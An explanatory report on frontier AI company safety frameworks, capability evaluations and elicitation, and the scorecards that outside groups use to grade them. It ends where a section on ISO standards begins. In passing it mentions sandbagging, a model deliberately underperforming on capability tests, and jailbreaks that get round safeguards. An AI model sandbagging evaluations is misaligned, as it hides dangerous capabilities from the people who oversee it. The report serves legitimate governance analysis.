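# The missing standards for frontier AI safety frameworks and AI evaluations

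## What a safety framework and an evaluation are, and what a standard would add

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify and test for severe risks in its most capable models, and what it will do about the results. "Frontier" means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The risks are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies give these policies different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI), and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

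Frameworks depend on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. No agreed standard specifies what a framework must contain to be credible, or how good an evaluation must be for a company to base a release decision on it. Each company writes its own rules and judges whether it has followed them.

### How a framework works

The reasoning in a safety framework starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, and ends with a decision. In Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons, for example, a person or small group with ordinary scientific training gets the expertise they lack from an AI model.

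The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic set this threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The evaluations come next. According to METR, those for biology include question sets written with experts and "uplift trials", which measure how much access to a model helps a novice.

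If the results show that the model has reached the threshold, the framework commits the company to stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Others limit how the model is used. For example, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that read users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In May 2025 it switched on a set of safeguards of both kinds, which it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). In a later post announcing a new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had taken such steps as a precaution, while still uncertain whether its models had passed a threshold.

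At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. They determine whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The last step is review. The company tests again as its models improve, reports its findings, and revises the framework accordingly.

Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments. It hoped they would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether the model has crossed the threshold and in getting decision-makers to accept an inconvenient result.

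### An evaluation, by example

To find out whether its model could break into computer systems, a company might build fifty small practice networks, hide a file in each, and count how many files the model retrieves. This test is an evaluation, and its score appears to be a fact about the model.

The number of files retrieved depends on more than the model. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps notes, and controls when it can try again. This software, including its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic, is called the harness. The model might retrieve eight files in a harness that allows one attempt, and thirty in a harness that allows ten attempts and has better tools. Elicitation is the work of getting the strongest performance a model can give in a test. If the company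 had set its threshold at twenty files, the quality of the elicitation would determine whether it had to add new safeguards.

The numbers are invented, but similar problems have occurred in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which testers run a task several times and keep the best result, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Still, poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, which is also the result that burdens a developer least.

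### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. A month later the British government, preparing to host the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a companion document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to help people read them. Its nine headings run from "responsible capability scaling", the if-then scheme described above, through model evaluations and security controls to audits of training data. The government offered the list as a "potential menu" and wrote that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination.

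In one passage that goes further than a menu of options, the UK government advised companies to tie each risk threshold to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. That is close to what a usable standard would need. But the government heavily qualified this advice in the next paragraph. It said that because the science of evaluation was so young, no set of such observations was likely to detect every identified risk reliably, and that companies might also weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings. The difficulty remained in 2026, when Anthropic gave much the same reason for loosening its own policy.

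In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework of this kind. Four more joined later. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first appeared that August, three of the sixteen had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with such policies. The other nine were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At about that time METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

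### Two lists of components

Once a dozen policies were in print, METR identified nine elements that recurred across them and recorded which companies had each one.

| Element | Policies with it, of twelve | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
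| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

Six of the twelve policies (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain all nine elements. Cohere's contains four. Only three elements appear in every policy, and two of those are more about maintaining the document than about the risk from the model. Elicitation appears in the fewest policies, though the meaning of every test score depends on it.

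A tick in this table also requires little. Under accountability, METR counts "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. Two companies can both get a tick for capability thresholds that differ substantially. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates a model as low-risk if its answers contain only information that is already public, a baseline that grows every year. The same test result could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. The policies also cover different threats. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Cohere's is largely about other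 matters, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

METR does not present any of this as a minimum. It warns readers of its index of the documents, *Published company policies*, not to take a listing as an endorsement of a policy's substance, and it describes its own sample frameworks as illustrations, not recommendations. Other groups have since scored the policies on their own scales.

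The second list comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks describes a "preliminary consensus" among members on five parts: identifying risks, setting capability or risk thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating the risks, and governing the whole process. The Forum matched each part to the Seoul commitments. Its members agreed that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but reported no broad consensus on other risks, including increasingly autonomous systems.

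Most of the brief describes what companies "should" or "may" do, often "as appropriate". For example, the Forum suggests that a company might repeat a risk assessment at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capabilities, but does not choose among them. A company could therefore follow the brief by repeating the assessment at every twofold increase or only at every sixfold one.

The Frontier Model Forum's list is firmest on the case where a model passes a threshold and the company has no effective safeguards for it. In that case, the company commits to appropriate action, such as restricting further development and public deployment. When only a handful of firms had published frameworks, the Forum could write that all of them contained this commitment. In METR's later table, Cohere's policy has no conditions for halting either development or deployment, and five others have conditions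 for only one of the two. As more companies published frameworks, the commitment went from universal to common. The weakness of deriving expectations from practice is that they can fall as practice does. The Forum did call its list non-exhaustive and a starting point.

### A policy its owner can rewrite

Even a demanding framework binds a company only as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic's framework is the best-documented example, partly because the company publishes old versions and explains its changes.

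The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise and described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

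Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and one for what it thinks the whole industry ought to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

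The policy deliberately imposes no delay in the case between these two, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

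Anthropic's announcement gave further reasons. Thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the highest level of security for model weights was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

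These are serious reasons, and the rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and obtain an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. But no one outside Anthropic's governance had to agree to the rewrite, which is what matters for the question of standards. Under the policy's own terms, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of that governance. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might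 drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. He also thought it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself so that it could not change course later.

A smaller example comes from 2024, when Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months and the company finished one round three days late. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be a good reason, but if an outside body's standard had set the interval, Anthropic would have had to persuade that body before changing it.

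Developers can also change their thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, the company had rewritten this test twice. Version 3.4 makes clear that the doubling applies to progress, not to researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective gain is ninefold, so two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue, whereas it wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration. It admitted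 that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Later events show how much room for judgment remained. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), which quotes the filing. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before it told investors this, it had published its assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true,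 but an outsider could hardly have derived either from the published test. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI, points out that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. Anthropic did declare it, so the incentive is evidently not decisive, though the company controlled the timing.

At the end of that month, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), which covers the same essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and not prompted by an incident. Although the company has given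 up its broad promise to pause, Version 3.4 leaves it free to delay at any time and requires it to do so in only the two situations above.

### What a standard would add

A standard here means a stated minimum that someone other than the company being judged has set or accepted, and that is precise enough for a framework or an evaluation to fall short of it. It can apply to different things, as the fifty practice networks illustrate.

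A process standard specifies the steps a company must carry out, such as running the network test before every release in a harness that allows at least ten attempts. A performance standard specifies the result it must reach, for example that with safeguards switched on the model gives an attacker useful help on no more than one network in fifty. A reporting standard specifies what the company must disclose whatever the result, such as the score, the number of attempts and the tools the model had. A company could meet the reporting standard by publishing an alarming score, and it could meet the process standard with a badly built test and learn nothing.

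Guidance differs from a standard because a company can decline it without breaking any rule, as with the British menu of 2023. A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can enforce it, but it may contain little of a standard. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets each developer decide the level of those thresholds. An industry could also adopt a strict standard that has no legal force.

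Fixing a minimum has a drawback, as Anthropic's changelog shows. Its first policy required testers to use 1% of computing power for elicitation and to leave a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with general requirements, because specific methods go out of date as research moves on and because nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be. This is a good reason not to write numbers into rules too early, but the change also removed requirements that an outsider could have checked.

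Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have since offered many candidates for this role, which differ so much in form that it helps to ask the same four questions about each.

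Rules differ in what they require, whether anyone could fail them, who checks compliance, and what follows from failure. A company can meet a duty to describe its thresholds by writing a few paragraphs, but it has to change its conduct to meet a duty to add safeguards at twenty networks. A rule that every conceivable framework satisfies does not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. The checker may be the company's own staff, a regulator, or a third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests the model or examines the developer's claims. Failure may lead to a delayed release, a fine, a poor public rating, or a new version of the policy.

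## Grading company frameworks without an agreed standard

Outsiders without legal power can penalize a company only by giving it a poor public rating, and research groups have issued public ratings since 2023. They had no agreed minimum to grade against, so each group first had to write down what it thought a good framework contains. METR compared policies by recording which elements each one included, but a grader also has to judge how good those elements are.

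### Seven criteria and six grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by three GovAI researchers, proposed a scheme that others could apply to any company's framework. The rubric has seven criteria, each with indicators to guide the grader (21 in all). Credibility and robustness are about whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment are about whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny are about whether third parties can give any assurance on these points.

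| Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | How likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable, if followed | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty and for failed tests or safeguards | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Commitment difficulty, developer competence, resources committed |
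| Compliance | How likely the company is to keep its commitments | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible are able to do the work | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

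The first indicator is the causal pathway, which is the reasoning that connects a threat model, a threshold, a test and a safeguard to a lower risk. For the fifty practice networks described earlier, a grader would ask why a model that retrieves twenty files should count as useful to a real attacker, and whether any experiment supports that connection. Experimental evidence counts for more than expert agreement, because experts may share a bias.

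This scheme judges a framework's credibility independently of what other companies do. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe, so even the best policy in the industry could get a low grade. The criteria can also conflict. A company can make its commitments more feasible by promising less, and the grader has to notice that this makes the framework less credible.

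A framework gets a grade from A to F on each criterion, based on how fully it satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. An A ("gold standard") means that any further improvement would be marginal, and a B leaves only minor areas for improvement. A C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, but the effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes". A D means that the framework partly satisfies the criterion but has major gaps. An E means that its weaknesses call its overall quality into question, and an F ("substandard") means that almost every part needs work. The scheme has no pass mark, but a regulator who wanted one could set it at B, the lowest grade at which the effort matches the stakes, or at C, the lowest at which the core is in place.

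*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* describes three ways to produce the grades. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than twenty, grade each criterion separately, and the organisers report the averages and the spread. In a Delphi study, the experts grade the framework, read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them at a workshop, and can then change their grades. A Delphi study brings out more arguments than a survey but takes longer, and participants may drift towards the view of the most prominent expert in the room. In an audit, independent experts see confidential documents, interview staff, and may watch the safety tests. Audits best suit the compliance and empowerment criteria, because it is hard to judge from a public document whether the safety staff have enough time or can resist pressure from the product team. But an audit costs more, and it works only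 if the developer cooperates and does not interfere.

Alaga and colleagues filled in a sample table of grades for five invented frameworks, rather than grading real companies. One framework gets an A for transparency and a D for credibility. Anyone could see exactly what that company had promised, but the promise would probably be inadequate. For this reason, they advise against a single overall grade. They write that a framework with an F on both credibility and robustness would deserve no praise, even with an A on everything else.

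For anyone who needs a total score, one suggestion is to multiply a framework's scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight, so that a very low score in one sharply lowers the total. The weights don't affect the ranking, however, because the same three weights multiply every framework's total.

### Sixty-five criteria, twelve companies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR covers. The assessors worked at SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes SaferAI's first rating system, which drew on everything a company had published. That system marked companies out of five, and none scored above four, the level it called strong. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management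 practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a new edition, SaferAI was using 65 criteria and scoring only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain this narrower scope by saying that a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once, and that large companies publish more of everything.

The assessors took the criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues, which combines risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking with emerging practice in AI. That paper divides risk management into four parts, which became the four dimensions of the score: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating (reducing) them, and governing the process. Each counts for 25% of the total. The assessors kept dividing the dimensions until they had criteria with a checklist for each.

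One example is risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. The first criterion requires a company to describe its tolerance in words for every type of risk, for example as a scenario it will not allow. A second criterion adds probabilities, and a third requires numbers for both probability and severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Other criteria cover the paired thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguard, that should keep risk below the tolerance. In the practice-network example, a company might write that if a model retrieves twenty files, its safeguards must stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get that kind of help.

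The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 0 means the framework never mentions the topic, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) for consistency. The team set the weights by its own view of what matters most. It also published its reasoning for every score, more than 100,000 words, so a company that objects to a score can see which sentence of its framework led to it.

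Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The other seven scored between 8% and 18%, with Cohere last, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on each criterion.

| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
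|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the highest top score of any dimension, and risk treatment narrowly has the highest median. Risk analysis and evaluation has the lowest top score, and risk identification the lowest median. Some of the low scores come from gaps that every company shares. All twelve companies score zero for stating a risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI sets a limit of a hundred deaths or $1 billion, but neither states what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scores above 10% for searching for unknown kinds of risk before release, or for setting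 numerical safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

The scoring also revealed changes that someone reading only the latest version would miss. Google DeepMind's second framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The third version refers only to "historical rates" and replaces three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in its commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that such edits may reflect learning, but neither company explained them. Anthropic did publish its reasons for version 3.0 of its framework.

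The assessment first appeared in December 2025. A revised text discusses version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but still scores version 2.2, so the 34% score is for a version the company has since replaced.

An earlier set of marks suggests some caution about small differences in score. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 score sheet with nearly the same criteria, gave Meta 33% for risk identification, and Stelling and colleagues later gave it 23%. They name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having changed their frameworks during the analysis, so most of Meta's ten-point drop probably came from the grading. The governance marks were steadier. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gave Anthropic 48% and Meta 15%, and Stelling and colleagues gave them 49% and 15%.

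### How weights change the order

Even if every grader agreed on every mark, the ranking would still depend on the weights. For example, a hypothetical framework X might be good at finding and analysing risks but have weak governance, while framework Y is the reverse.

| | Framework X | Framework Y |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 60% | 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 50% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 30% | 40% |
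| Risk governance | 20% | 70% |
| Total if each dimension counts for 25% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Total if governance counts for 40% and the others for 20% each | 36% | 44% |

X ranks first with equal weights, and Y ranks first when governance gets more weight, even though neither company's framework has changed. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 40%, only X would pass under the first set of weights and only Y under the second. Both sets are defensible. Someone who thinks the main danger is an unforeseen risk will favour X, while someone who thinks it is an executive ignoring the test results will favour Y.

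The real scores at the top are almost as sensitive to the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score. If risk identification counted for 35% and governance for 15%, Anthropic would have about 32% and OpenAI about 33%.

A weighted average also lets a company make up for a missing commitment with unrelated strengths. The criterion on halting development when the required safeguards are not achievable carries 3.25% of the total, because it counts for 20% of a group of criteria that counts for 65% of a dimension that counts for 25% of the total. In principle, a company could refuse ever to halt and still score 96.75%. Anthropic received half marks on this criterion, and losing them would have lowered its total by about 1.6 points. A company with no risk officer and no whistleblower protection could gain that much by adding both, since those two criteria together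 carry about 1.7% of the total, but few people who worry about catastrophic risk would accept that exchange.

These features explain why a grade is not yet a standard. The 34% measures how Anthropic's text compares with a long list of desirable commitments and with other companies' texts, not whether the framework is adequate. Turning the grade into a standard would require someone with the authority to settle the weights, choose a pass mark, and decide which failures cannot be offset by strengths elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues do none of this and call their benchmark "aspirational".

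Other graders have used other benchmarks, with very different results. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* scored companies' statements for the 2023 summit against the British government's list of emerging practices, and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. Stelling and colleagues gave them 34% and 18%. The two studies graded different documents, but much of the gap probably comes from the benchmarks, since the government's list is easier to satisfy than one drawn from nuclear power. The ranking of companies can also change. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to their focus on explicit commitments in the framework, where others also count safety research and published test results.

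The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. For safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Anthropic also ranked first overall, with a C+. Yet the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

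### Do criteria from nuclear power and aviation fit AI?

One objection to the 65 criteria is that they come from industries that know far more about their risks. Airlines and nuclear operators built their safety practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. Frontier AI has no such record, and its developers are trying to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown. Low marks might therefore mean only that the graders asked for something no one can do yet.

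Stelling and colleagues concede part of this, writing that effective risk management for AI may need methods that do not exist. They use the peer ceilings to distinguish missing methods from known practices that companies have not adopted. Board risk committees, internal audit and dedicated risk officers are long established in banking and elsewhere. At least one AI company has committed to a version of most of them, which is why the governance ceiling is 75%. The median governance score is 20%, which suggests that the other companies could adopt these practices but have not. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, so the methods themselves may be missing.

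This reply works well for governance. A company does not need a new science to appoint a risk officer whose job is separate from launching products, yet the median score on that criterion is zero. The objection remains fairly strong for risk analysis. When all twelve companies score zero on a criterion, the score alone does not show whether they are unwilling or unable to meet it. The lack of an accident record makes numbers harder to produce, but if the first serious accident could be irreversible, as Stelling and colleagues point out, the industry cannot rely on learning from accidents as other industries did.

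The peer ceiling needs careful interpretation. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the assessors regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from these companies. It may also be that a company whose models are unlikely to reach a threshold soon can write ambitious text without having to act on it soon. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, sets the 90% ceiling on management risk committees, where the next-best score is 25%. The assessment discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. This gives outsiders a reason to want a grader with no such connection, though it does not show that the scores are biased.

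### A document is not conduct

A second objection is that any score based on published text may not reflect a company's conduct, since a company could ignore an excellent framework or behave carefully despite a vague one. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's broken commitment to share evaluation results. The company made the commitment in its framework but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) likewise found a persistent gap between frameworks and practice across the industry.

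The assessors reply that they chose practices a company ought to state publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This argument has some merit, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise it has not made. A clear commitment gives staff, journalists and regulators something to compare with later events, as xAI's did. The score is best read as a measure of how far a company has made public commitments that it could be shown to have broken.

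The grades measure what a framework document covers better than they measure its quality, because Stelling and colleagues check whether it describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn marks for a precise capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for a commitment to outside audits by people who lack the necessary skill. Public grading may also encourage companies to write strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

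Audits, the third method in the 2024 rubric, are the obvious remedy, since an auditor can compare the framework with what staff did. But auditors need to reach their conclusions independently of the company. One of the 65 criteria is a commitment to let external evaluators report their findings without interference or suppression, and all twelve companies score zero on it. Alaga and colleagues argue that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should make the final judgment, with input from academia and civil society.

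### The missing probabilities

Most outside assessments criticize frameworks for never stating how much risk the company is prepared to take. An early example is *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' response to a request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. Its nine proposed criteria include a statement of the risk the developer considers acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. A framework should also cover the whole range of catastrophic risks, including unknown ones. It should define its thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible, and describe its evaluation procedures in detail. For each threshold, it should specify in advance safeguards that are effective against the risk.

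The Federation found that neither company had said how much risk it would accept, and that their thresholds left too much open to interpretation. OpenAI's "high" level for biological and similar weapons, for example, included a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training, and reasonable people could disagree about when a model does that. After safeguards, OpenAI could release only models rated "medium" or below, and could continue developing only models rated "high" or below, so these limits were only as precise as the definitions of the levels.

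Despite these faults, the Federation judged the frameworks a net benefit, since both companies had made burdensome promises that no law required. It warned against making frameworks too precise too soon, because developers might follow outdated checklists instead of using their judgment. It also thought that voluntary frameworks could not replace public policy. One company's models may look tolerable even when the combined risk from all companies is dangerous, as with emissions from a single factory, and a reassuring framework might make governments feel less urgency about regulation.

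In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw a much harsher conclusion from a similar gap. They wrote it for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which contributors speak for themselves, not for the institute. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but focused on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, which they considered stronger.

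They compare frontier development to walking through a minefield. A sensible walker avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting mines, and allows for those they cannot yet detect. In their view, most frameworks attempt the first task, some have started on the second, mainly through research, and the third is largely absent. The companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, but a risk assessment should estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has foreseen.

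For a framework to prevent a catastrophe, the company must have anticipated the dangerous ability, its tests must detect it, and its safeguards must hold. Collman and colleagues want an estimate of how likely each of these steps is to fail. In a hypothetical case where each step independently has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The frameworks contain no such estimates and describe no process for producing them.

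Testing can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A model may score low because testers elicited its capabilities poorly or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Collman and colleagues object that companies nonetheless write as if a low score proved that a model lacks a capability. They would add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards are appropriate for all its current models.

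Collman and colleagues' best example concerns persuasion. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the ability was not yet well enough understood. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that none of the threats it left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. They argue that these two positions are inconsistent. An estimate that the risk was below some stated level would have justified leaving persuasion out, but a lack of understanding is a reason to think the risk might be large.

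The critique's central factual claim stands. Stelling and colleagues, with a different method and more than twice as many companies, also found no framework that puts numbers on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm the company would tolerate. Anthropic's later admission that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected supports the charge of overconfidence. Collman and colleagues' explanation for the omissions is less secure. They argue that the omissions are no coincidence, because an honest estimate would reveal how reckless it is to continue and put off investors. Companies do have that incentive, but the same omissions would appear if their staff did not know how to estimate these risks.

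A defender of the companies could also answer that a probability for an unknown danger would be a guess, and that publishing it would suggest even more confidence than leaving it out. Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number even when it is a guess, as long as the company states the uncertainty and updates the estimate. They cite NASA, which publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

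The disagreement is partly about two numbers, how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe and how much risk a company is willing to impose on other people. The science needed to estimate the first is still immature, so companies can fairly say they don't know it. The second is a decision, which a company can state before it is able to measure anything. If a framework set the limit at one chance in ten thousand per year, outsiders could argue that this was too high and ask how the company knew it was meeting the limit.

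## What existing ISO and European standards cover

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish standards on managing risk, including some written for AI. Following them gives a company a more orderly process for finding and reducing risks. But the main ones do not set a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must act, and their drafters did not have today's general-purpose models in mind. The European Union has given some AI standards legal effect, but so far none for general-purpose models.

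### How a formal standard is made and what a certificate proves

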